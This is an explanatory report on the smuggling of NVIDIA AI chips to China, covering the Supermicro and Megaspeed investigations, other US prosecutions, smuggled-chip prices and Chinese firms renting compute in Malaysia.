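- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

Prosecutors charged all three with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The first charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They had Company-1 order servers as if for its own use, and Company-1 then sent them on to China in unmarked boxes. The defendants and Company-1 gave Supermicro's compliance staff false records. They also put thousands of dummy servers in warehouses to stand in for the real ones, which had already left for China.

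Supermicro audited one of these warehouses in August 2025. In December a Commerce Department officer inspected the supposed stock, and Sun made false statements to the officer, according to the indictment as reported in the Reuters article *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026).

Prosecutors say the conspiracy began around October 2023, the month BIS tightened its chip rules, and that Company-1 made its purchases in 2024 and 2025. They give a figure for servers reaching China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when the defendants allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth, a fifth of the total.

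The AI Diffusion Rule may explain the hurry. It would have required a licence to send such chips to Southeast Asia from mid-May 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it only that month. Fortune (2026) quotes a message in which Liaw offered an executive "all your 512 x B200 by Feb" and urged quick action before 13 May.

### How many chips, and which ones

The indictment covers servers with H100s, H200s and B200s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. Counting a B200 as 2.5 H100s gives

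40,000 × 2.5 + 40,000 × 1 = 140,000 H100e

This is about 30% of what China had legally bought before the first H200 arrived. At eight chips per server, it would be about 10,000 servers, which fits the claim that the defendants needed thousands of dummy servers.

Some of the servers may not have gone to China. The indictment says that most did, and that Company-1 had nowhere to store or use so many. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China, or roughly 70,000 to 140,000 H100e. If China got only the $510 million worth that prosecutors specify, it would have received about 29,000 H100e, assuming the same mix of chips.

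The B200s matter most because they belong to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, whose data-centre chips the US government has never let the company sell to China. Epoch AI dates the first B200 diversions to April 2025 and finds that the scheme then shifted heavily towards them. Until that month, the H20 was the best NVIDIA chip that Chinese companies could buy legally. A B200 does 8-bit arithmetic about 17 times as fast, so smugglers could supply the same computing power with far fewer chips.

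### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in a Manhattan federal court on 8 October 2026. One of them, conspiracy to obstruct justice, was not among the charges announced in March. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun made a deal with prosecutors and that the court will sentence him in September 2027.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). The lawyer argued that the company's response could contain documents useful to the defence. Chang has not appeared in court, and the Justice Department called him a fugitive in March.

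Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that somebody diverted Supermicro's servers to China, but it doesn't prove that Liaw took part or establish how much of the $2.5 billion worth of servers arrived. Given these dates, Sun could testify at Liaw's trial before learning his own sentence.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company ended Sun's contract, cut ties with the other two and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. It had also dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its rules, according to Fortune (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US-listed companies, has demanded documents about several customers, including the one in the indictment.

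The investigation has spread to Taiwan, which indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly helping to forge documents that hid illegal server exports to China. They include a senior manager at NVIDIA and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which reposts an Ars Technica article.

Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that it was also investigating Supermicro, and complained that the company had provided only limited cooperation. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* also reports Supermicro's reply that it has been responsive. Company-1 appears not to be Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that US prosecutors are also investigating, and Supermicro says Megaspeed was never its customer.

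### Operation Gatekeeper

On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that bought NVIDIA chips inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in payments from China.

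Much less than $160 million worth of the chips reached China. The Wire China reports that Hsu agreed to buy just over 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo, saying they were for customers in the United States or Thailand. His first order, of up to 480 chips, reached a company in Shenzhen. BIS agents intercepted part of the second order in Atlanta in February 2025, and in May, after a tip, they removed more chips from a warehouse in New Jersey.

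Based on Hsu's plea agreement, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that probably reached China, about a quarter of those he had agreed to buy. Hsu paid roughly $23,000 a chip, which puts their value at about $40 million.

The network did not realise that the US government had its chips. Its members thought somebody had stolen them, so they paid a $1 million ransom into a bank account that the government controlled.

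Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who allegedly organised the relabelling of the chips, and Benlin Yuan, who allegedly helped recover them. Both had pleaded not guilty by March 2026. Lenovo says Hsu deceived it, and nothing in the court documents indicates that the company knew what he was doing.

The announcement came on the day President Trump said NVIDIA could sell H200s to China. The timing was awkward for the prosecutors, but Trump's decision doesn't change the case much, since Hsu had no licence and lied about where the chips were going.

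### The October arrest and the other US cases

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade, a computer company near Los Angeles. The FBI alleges that he sold servers to the Chinese government, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that two companies based in Malaysia sent Earthmade more than $176 million in 2024 alone.

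The servers held A100s and H100s, which were older than the chips in Supermicro's best servers. One purchase order lists 27 H100 servers for $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. If Lui had spent the whole $300 million on servers at that price, he would have sent China about 8,500 chips.

Prosecutors have also brought three separate cases. In August 2025 they charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. That November they charged four people in Florida case. In March 2026 they charged three more people over an order for 750 servers placed in the names of Thai companies, and 600 of those servers contained a controlled chip, according to the Justice Department. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which Moolenaar chairs, lists the companies and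 payments involved.

| Case | Announced | Defendants | Value | What the value covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | March 2026 | 3 | about $2.5 billion | all purchases by the front company |
| Earthmade | October 2026 | 1 | over $300 million | servers allegedly sent to China |
| Thai front companies | March 2026 | 3 | about $170 million | one order |
| Operation Gatekeeper | December 2025 | 4 | at least $160 million | exports and attempted exports |
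| ALX Solutions (Geng and Yang) | August 2025 | 2 | tens of millions of dollars | chips allegedly exported |
| Janford Realtor (Florida) | November 2025 | 4 | $3.9 million | payments from China |

These six investigations have 17 defendants, counting Hao Global. At least three of them, Sun, Hsu and Hao Global, have pleaded guilty.

The values can't be added up to show what China received, because some cover orders and others cover deliveries, but the Supermicro case is more than three times the size of the other five combined. A count of known smuggling in February 2026 would have left out most of what was known a month later, and another scheme of that size could change the total by a similar amount.

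Prison sentences for chip smuggling can be light. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026). The prosecutors' office that announced the sentence had also charged Geng and Yang, so the defendant may be one of them.

### Dealers in China

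US law makes it a crime to send these chips to China without a licence, but Epoch AI notes that selling them inside China is legal. So dealers there can advertise. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors offering banned chips online and spoke to 25 of them. Many said they got dozens of chips a month. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11 sellers, one of whom described a single order of 2,000 chips.

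The number of dealers is a poor guide to the size of the trade. Epoch AI assumes that a typical dealer could have sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Some shops may also have advertised chips they didn't have, or offered the same chips as other shops.

A few large dealers can have a large effect on the market. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of banned chips reached China in about three months, from April to July 2025, while the United States was also blocking the H20. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for nearly $400 million. The B200 was the most popular chip and the easiest to find.

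Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion corresponds to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Over the same months, NVIDIA lost sales of roughly 900,000 to 1 million H20s, equal to 135,000 to 150,000 H100e. The smuggled chips made up for about 30% of the lost arithmetic capacity, at about a tenth of the cost. But the H20s would have had around 25 times as much total memory bandwidth as the smuggled chips, so smuggling was a fair substitute for training models but a very poor one for running the industry's chatbots.

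Some of these chips probably came from the alleged smugglers in the Supermicro case. The servers they diverted in April and May were worth $510 million at the manufacturer's prices, but Epoch AI thinks dealers may charge 1.5 to 2 times as much. At that markup, the servers would have sold for between $765 million and just over $1 billion, enough to account for most of what the Financial Times found. Dealers were also selling Dell and Asus servers, so the two totals can't overlap completely, but adding them would almost certainly count many chips twice.

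### Restricted chips in university contracts

State institutions buy some of these chips through public contracts. C4ADS, a US non-profit research group, searched procurement records from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted US-designed chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million).

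The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government institute, bought four A100s for a communications platform. Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800s to control a container terminal remotely. Regional resellers without an NVIDIA licence often handled the sales, and the chips were often a small part of the order.

Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, so this is a tiny part of the trade, and smugglers may not have brought them all in. NVIDIA once sold both the A100 and the A800 to China legally, so a reseller might have had some left or bought them second-hand. The contracts are better evidence that Chinese institutions feel little need to hide such purchases. C4ADS also worries about some buyers' links to the defence industry, though the stated uses in its examples are civilian.

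### What a smuggled server costs

In October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) on China's unofficial market. A Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan (nearly $3 million). The table compares these prices with the September prices of Huawei's cards.

| Chip | Price per chip (yuan) | Price per H100e (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| H200, in an unofficial server | 750,000 | 750,000 |
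| Blackwell, in an unofficial server | 2,500,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 250,000 | about 500,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 110,000 | about 143,000 |

The NVIDIA prices include the rest of the server, but that can't explain a fivefold difference between the H200 and the 910C. The difference is partly because Huawei had sold out of the 910C, which meant that many buyers couldn't get one at that price. NVIDIA's chips also have faster memory and run the software that most Chinese developers already use. Blackwell chips cost more than H200s even per unit of 8-bit arithmetic, presumably because buyers also value their 4-bit arithmetic and know that no legal supply is coming.

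Beijing is helping to keep the price of smuggled H200s up by not letting in the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong. If it did, the premium on smuggled H200s would probably collapse within weeks, while the premium on Blackwells might hardly move.

Prices like these attract new smugglers. Lui allegedly paid about $281,000 for an H100 server. A trader who could still buy an H200 server abroad for $300,000 and sell it in China for $850,000 would make $550,000 before transport and other costs. The memory shortage has probably raised prices abroad too, so the real margin may be smaller. Erich Grunewald, who estimated Huawei's production, told The Wire China that many smugglers are opportunists with an ordinary trading business who notice how profitable AI chips are. Such people don't need a large network, and arresting one does little to discourage the next if it also raises the price.

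But supply has not kept pace with demand, and the price of smuggled H200s tripled in a year. If smugglers could bring in as many as they wanted, they would undercut one another until the price fell back towards the cost of buying and moving a server. The prosecutions may have contributed to the increase, although China's general shortage of computing power would have raised prices anyway.

### NVIDIA's reply

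An NVIDIA spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled chips was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", because such systems are huge and complex and the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products. Smuggled servers also don't get official software updates, according to Jacobs in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*.

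Lack of service is a drawback of smuggled chips, especially for large buyers. A university with one server can wait for a replacement part or do without the broken chip. A company that trains a model on thousands of chips has to expect regular failures, and each one can hold up the rest. Without the manufacturer's help, it has to find spare parts and engineers who know the system. It also can't complain to NVIDIA if a dealer sells it faulty goods.

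"Nonstarter" goes too far, though, because Chinese buyers know about these problems and were still willing to pay nearly $3 million for a Blackwell server. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, thinks that schemes like Operation Gatekeeper can't supply clusters of 100,000 chips or more, but that a few thousand chips could be useful to research institutes or the military. The Supermicro scheme was more than ten times larger than Operation Gatekeeper. Even if its brokers split the chips among many customers, some could have received enough for serious training. US officials believe that DeepSeek has used smuggled Blackwells.

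NVIDIA also denies that the Chinese military needs its products. Its spokesperson says China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". China could well have enough for its military, because an army may need far fewer chips than a company that serves a chatbot to the public. But a surplus of millions is hard to believe, since ChinaTalk counts only about 2.5 million Chinese-designed AI chips in total, and by autumn 2026 Chinese companies were competing for every one they could get.

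NVIDIA says it sells mainly to well-known partners, works with them to follow US rules and acts when it finds a violation. This puts much of the burden on server makers. Grunewald argues that NVIDIA isn't really to blame if it checks its customers properly and a server maker fails to check the next buyer. That is reasonable in Lenovo's case, but if the Taiwanese indictment is right about NVIDIA's manager, NVIDIA's position is harder to defend.

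### Checking where a chip is

The Supermicro case shows the weakness of inspections that depend on counting boxes. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP urged Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require security mechanisms on exported AI chips. The department could choose any technique that reliably detects diversion.

One possible way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer in a known place sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen are about 2,500 kilometres apart, so a signal takes at least 17 milliseconds to make the round trip. If a chip replies to a computer in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shenzhen.

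A slow response proves much less, since an ordinary network fault can cause one, and an operator can prevent any response by disconnecting the chip. Regulators would have to decide how long a chip could go without responding before they sent someone to check. For a few servers, this might produce many false alarms. It should work much better against a scheme like the one at Supermicro, because no dummy server could have responded, and Company-1 would have had to explain why thousands of new machines were all failing to respond at the same time.

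Jacobs reports that industry leaders doubt location tracking would fully stop the trade. They are probably right, but a check that forced smugglers to work in small batches would still make it much harder to build a large cluster. It would do less about chips already in China, unless NVIDIA could add the check through a software update and the owners chose to install it.

Rewarding informants might be a cheaper improvement. According to Grunewald, the person whose tip led agents to the New Jersey warehouse expected nothing for it. He supports a bill that would give people better reasons to report violations, and suggests that informants could receive a percentage of the penalty. BIS would also need enough staff to investigate the tips, and The Wire China found in March 2026 that employees had been leaving the bureau steadily for more than a year.

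## Megaspeed and the line between smuggling chips and renting them out

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought nearly twice as much NVIDIA hardware as the front company in the Supermicro case, but US prosecutors have charged nobody over the purchases. It rents computing power to Chinese customers, mainly Alibaba, from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed such rentals as long as the chips stayed outside China, Megaspeed was not really a Chinese company, and it was not buying them on a Chinese company's behalf.

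All three conditions are hard to check from outside. Customs records show a server arriving in Malaysia, but not whether it then runs in Johor for Alibaba's engineers or leaves for Shanghai a week later.

### Who owns Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. In early 2023, five months after the first US chip controls, 7Road sold the unit to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. That November, her company sold it to Swiftdata, a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, who now runs Megaspeed. Four days later, NVIDIA made Megaspeed an official cloud partner, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025).

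NVIDIA says that Megaspeed is owned and operated entirely outside China and has no Chinese shareholders. That matches the recorded ownership, but it is less clear who was in charge. Huang was formally a director only from March to November 2023, yet the company says she left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Singapore barred her from returning in February 2026 because she had given investigators inaccurate information about her role. (US intelligence agencies reportedly also suspect her of working for the Chinese state. Beijing calls this a smear, and Reuters could not verify it.)

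If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were Chinese, the worldwide licence requirement of 2023 would apply to the company even if no chip ever reached China.

### Alibaba's money

Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware containing 136,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, NVIDIA's AI chips). These figures come from Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, as reported in MEXC's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*.

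Alibaba probably supplied much of the money. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid up to $474 million in advance that June, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*, a Bloomberg report. Megaspeed's first recorded NVIDIA servers arrived in Indonesia and Malaysia that month. In return for the advance, Apex received security over shares in Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Speedmatrix also pledged computer and network equipment, which Apex could claim if Speedmatrix broke its obligations, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026).

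A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was essentially a deposit and that such deposits are standard practice. Megaspeed is a neocloud, a company that specialises in renting out AI chips, and neoclouds often wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy hardware.

Megaspeed's internal records show how closely its purchases followed Alibaba's orders. Reuters reviewed 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth a total of $13.3 billion, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest ones. The total includes deposits, loans and overlapping deals, so it isn't comparable with the $4.6 billion of imports.

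Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers from Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. One of Apex's agreements covers exactly 2,248 "computing modules". In July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules from Aivres for $804 million. At $3.2 million each, these must be full racks of 72 Blackwell chips, and each chip performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

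249 × 72 × 2,500 trillion = 44.82 million trillion operations a second

This equals 44,820 petaflops. Reuters lists a $1.1 billion supplementary agreement among Apex's deals that adds the same capacity, with delivery due by 28 February 2026. The match is too exact to be a coincidence. At eight chips per H200 server, the two orders total about 36,000 chips, which Megaspeed seems to have bought specifically for Alibaba.

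This is good evidence that Megaspeed had a real rental business, and it makes large-scale smuggling somewhat less likely, because Alibaba would be unlikely to keep paying for capacity it didn't get. But it also raises a legal problem, because US rules since 2023 have restricted shipments of chips acquired on behalf of Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters report. The records include a refundable Apex deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 modules, or about $3.4 million each, slightly more than Speedmatrix agreed to pay for a GB300 rack. A customer that deposits the full price of a machine, reserves it for years and has a claim on it if things go wrong is close to owning it.

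Alibaba would still have been renting in the sense that Megaspeed held legal title to the hardware and ran it. No court has ruled on whether that is enough to distinguish the arrangement from smuggling.

### The missing 50,000

The dispute over smuggling begins with a subtraction. NVIDIA catalogued about 86,000 of Megaspeed's GPUs on site:

136,000 imported − 86,000 catalogued = 50,000 unaccounted for

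Most of these are probably Blackwells. Bloomberg found that Blackwells made up more than half of the imports, while NVIDIA's teams saw only a few thousand of them in the data centres. "More than half" probably refers to value, because if it referred to the number of chips, well over 60,000 Blackwells would be missing, more than the whole shortfall. At $45,000 each, the price per chip of the GB300 racks, about 55,000 Blackwells would cost $2.5 billion, just over half of the $4.6 billion.

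At 2.5 H100s per chip, 50,000 Blackwells would equal about 125,000 H100e, nearly as much computing power as the front company in the Supermicro case bought in total.

Some of the missing chips may have been in storage. An NVIDIA official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware there had not gone to China, but would not say whether the stored chips accounted for the missing ones. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, from October 2025, also describes Megaspeed's NVIDIA orders in boxes at a technology park in Johor. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule's deadline of 15 May 2025, so it may well have bought chips faster than it could install them, though a smuggler would also have hurried to beat the deadline. If the chips were stored, there should be warehouse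 receipts and serial numbers that an inspector can check against NVIDIA's sales. Seeing the boxes is not enough, as the dummy servers in the Supermicro case showed.

A related possibility is that the data centres weren't ready. In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded an agreement for 96 megawatts of capacity with YTL, a Malaysian data-centre operator. A 72-chip Blackwell rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so 96 megawatts would be enough for about 50,000 chips, almost exactly the number missing. If delay is the explanation, electricity use at the sites should have risen during 2026, and later inspections should have found more chips running. But Megaspeed also lost capacity for about 38,000 Blackwells. Bridge Data Centres, another operator in Malaysia, told lenders in February 2026 that it had given Megaspeed's 68.4 megawatts to a different company, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s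 data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026).

Megaspeed could also have moved chips to its affiliates. Its records include an internal deal for 200 H200 servers and plans for a data centre in Bangkok, outside the two countries whose customs data Bloomberg used. A transfer to Thailand should appear in Malaysian export records and Thai import records, and since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for re-exporting high-performance US chips. A transfer within Malaysia might be recorded only in an invoice. If Megaspeed sent servers from Malaysia to Indonesia, Bloomberg could have counted them twice, which would overstate the gap.

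Outsiders can't be sure which companies to check. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts list the Malaysian company MSFusion as a subsidiary, but MSFusion denies any equity link, according to Lowyat.NET's *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*.

If the chips went to China, some of their serial numbers should turn up there. In November 2026 Bloomberg traced one GB300 rack to a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that a Chinese company had offered the rack as collateral for a bank loan and that the filing included its serial number. Bloomberg had earlier found that a Chinese company with Megaspeed's branding was advertising jobs involving restricted NVIDIA chips near the Shanghai site.

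The rack strengthens the suspicion, but it doesn't show that Megaspeed supplied it, and nobody has established its route. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, built it, while the GB300 racks in Megaspeed's records came from Aivres. The rack also holds only 72 chips. All 50,000 missing chips would fill about 700 such racks, weighing more than 1,000 tonnes in total. Smugglers could take the racks apart or spread them over many shipments, but that much freight should leave some trace in Malaysia or Indonesia.

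Storage and delay could plausibly explain much of the gap, given how quickly Megaspeed bought chips, but they become less convincing with time. Most of the Blackwells had been in Southeast Asia for over six months when Bloomberg published its count in December 2025, and leaving $2 billion of chips idle for that long would be costly for a rental business.

### What NVIDIA and Megaspeed say

NVIDIA says it has found no evidence of diversion. In mid-November 2025 it said its visits had confirmed that Megaspeed's GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said only that it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. NVIDIA can match serial numbers to sales better than anyone outside Megaspeed, so its finding carries some weight. But it profited from the sales and would be embarrassed to find diversion. It has not published an inventory that would let others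 check its finding.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and NVIDIA had all carried out inspections or reviews and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. Only NVIDIA has confirmed this. The Malaysian ministry said in November 2026 that it "has never cleared" the company and that its own visits were routine monitoring. The ministry is now working with customs to determine whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. After the BIS inspection, the US Justice Department took over the case.

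### The US investigation

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments published an unusual joint statement on the case, which Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises:

- In 2024 Commerce opened an investigation after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 it asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list the same month.
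- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement announced no charges and did not say which rules Megaspeed might have broken.

The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of NVIDIA chips for another eight months after the "no sell" listing. NVIDIA replied that the Commerce Department had given permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. The Times put Megaspeed's purchases up to February 2026 at $4.8 billion, according to The Rakyat Post's *Nvidia Chip Controversy With Malaysian Links, But MITI Says No Probe Yet* (2026).

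These later shipments probably included the GB300 racks for Alibaba, which Speedmatrix ordered a month after the listing and had to deliver by the end of February. The seller on paper was Aivres. NVIDIA sells most of its data-centre chips through such intermediaries, so a "no sell" list works only if NVIDIA enforces it on them too. NVIDIA now says it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

If NVIDIA is right about the permission, Commerce allowed hardware worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and perhaps billions, to reach a company it had been investigating since the previous year. Officials may have wanted to see where the chips went, or they may have had too little evidence to stop an otherwise legal sale.

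### The blacklist and NVIDIA's board

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, several affiliates and Alibaba's Apex to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS can cite such a risk without finding that any chip reached China. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will fight the listing.

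Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the listing will do little because BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation, which would have extended it to more foreign-made goods, such as the chips TSMC makes for NVIDIA. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that advanced AI chips already need a licence under a separate worldwide rule, and that BIS will now deny Megaspeed's applications by default. The omission therefore seems to matter mainly for weaker chips. Malaysia has also said it will advise data centres not to host the listed companies, which could do more than the listing to disrupt Megaspeed's use of the chips it already has.

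The case has changed how NVIDIA oversees its exports, at least on paper. Jensen Huang resigned as CEO shortly before the halt to H200 shipments, after reports about his connection to Megaspeed's former head. The board reinstated him on 23 November but has kept its new export control committee of independent directors and is looking for a chief compliance officer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026).

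Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs. If the firm matches serial numbers to machines that inspectors can see running, it could establish where most of the 136,000 chips are. Even if every chip turned out to be in Malaysia or Indonesia, the inventory would not show whether Megaspeed bought them for itself or for Alibaba, and prosecutors could still bring a case on that question.

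## ByteDance and the clusters Chinese firms rent abroad

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, rents chips abroad, much as Alibaba did from Megaspeed. It probably rents more of them than any other Chinese company. Most of the chips it rents seem to be in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ByteDance has also rented chips in Norway and held talks about renting more in Indonesia.

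### Who does what in a rental deal

A typical deal involves a property company, a cloud company and a Chinese customer. The property company owns the building and supplies power and cooling. The cloud company buys the chips, usually inside finished servers, and runs them. The customer reserves the chips for several years, often through a subsidiary in Singapore, and its engineers use them remotely.

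DayOne, a Singapore company that began as the international arm of the Chinese data-centre operator GDS, is a leading landlord in Johor. It rents out space by the megawatt for 10 to 15 years, according to 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), a summary of DayOne's prospectus. Customers install their own servers and must pay for the agreed capacity whether they use it or not.

Contracts for the chips are shorter, lasting five to seven years according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article. Whoever leases the building may therefore have to fill it with newer chips, and find someone to use them, halfway through the lease.

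Banks often pay for much of the hardware. Nscale, a London cloud company, borrowed $105 million from Macquarie to help finance 2,304 B200s in Glomfjord, Norway, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*. ByteDance's Singapore unit, Spring, rented the chips. The loan comes to about $46,000 a chip, which is close to what Megaspeed paid for each newer chip in its GB300 racks, so the loan probably covered most of the cost. If so, Macquarie depends heavily on Spring continuing to pay.

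### Why this was lawful

Until November 2026, a cloud company without a Chinese parent could rent its chips to ByteDance because the export rules covered who received a chip, not who used it. When an engineer in Beijing ran a program on Oracle's chips, the chips stayed where they were, so the Commerce Department did not treat this as an export. *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026) notes that ByteDance also benefited from not being on the Entity List.

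BIS could have attached conditions about remote users to its export licences, but Tan finds that it had not done so. Chinese companies could also legally rent chips from data centres in the United States. Tan thinks they probably did, but preferred other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

### ByteDance in Johor

Oracle, the American software and cloud company, is ByteDance's main known supplier in the region. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) credits the two companies' relationship with making Johor the world's second-largest AI hub. Erich Grunewald, drawing on SemiAnalysis, the firm behind that paper, expected Oracle's largest cluster for ByteDance to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by summer 2026. At 2.5 H100s each, that is about 625,000 H100e, more computing power than all the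 chips China had bought legally before the H200.

Neither company has confirmed that number, and the available filings contain no chip counts for Johor. DayOne's prospectus attributes 69.2% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 to an unnamed technology company with a leading short-form video platform, according to The Business Times' *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO*. The Information's sources identified the customer as ByteDance. Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) had described ByteDance as DayOne's largest customer.

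The Information also reported that ByteDance had committed to 838 megawatts at DayOne's sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland. If all of that power went to B300s, it could run about 1.1 million H100e. But the capacity was reportedly for video services and online shopping, which need many ordinary servers, and some of it may not be ready yet.

It is also unclear who owns the AI chips in the space that ByteDance leases. DayOne's customers normally bring their own servers, but ByteDance would have needed a US licence to own controlled chips, even in Malaysia. If it followed the rules, any controlled chips there belong to another company. That company could be Oracle, which also rents space from DayOne and accounts for about 15% of DayOne's revenue.

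Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) gives the best public estimate of what is in the buildings. Based on satellite images, it puts DayOne's main Johor campus at 584,000 H100e and 473 megawatts in October 2026. The chips' owner is unknown. The estimate is close to Grunewald's figure for the Oracle cluster, and the two may cover many of the same chips, so adding them could double-count those chips.

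Epoch AI estimates the campus's power from its cooling equipment and company disclosures, then works out how many chips that power could run. The campus's first two buildings hold 34,000 H100e on 50 megawatts, a ratio consistent with H100s. Epoch AI credits the later buildings with almost twice as much computing power per megawatt because it thinks they contain B300s. If the whole campus used H100s, it would have only about 320,000 H100e.

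The date is also uncertain, because four buildings that account for just over half of the total still looked unfinished in early April. Epoch AI assumed they would take three months to finish and three more to reach full capacity, and so would be running by October.

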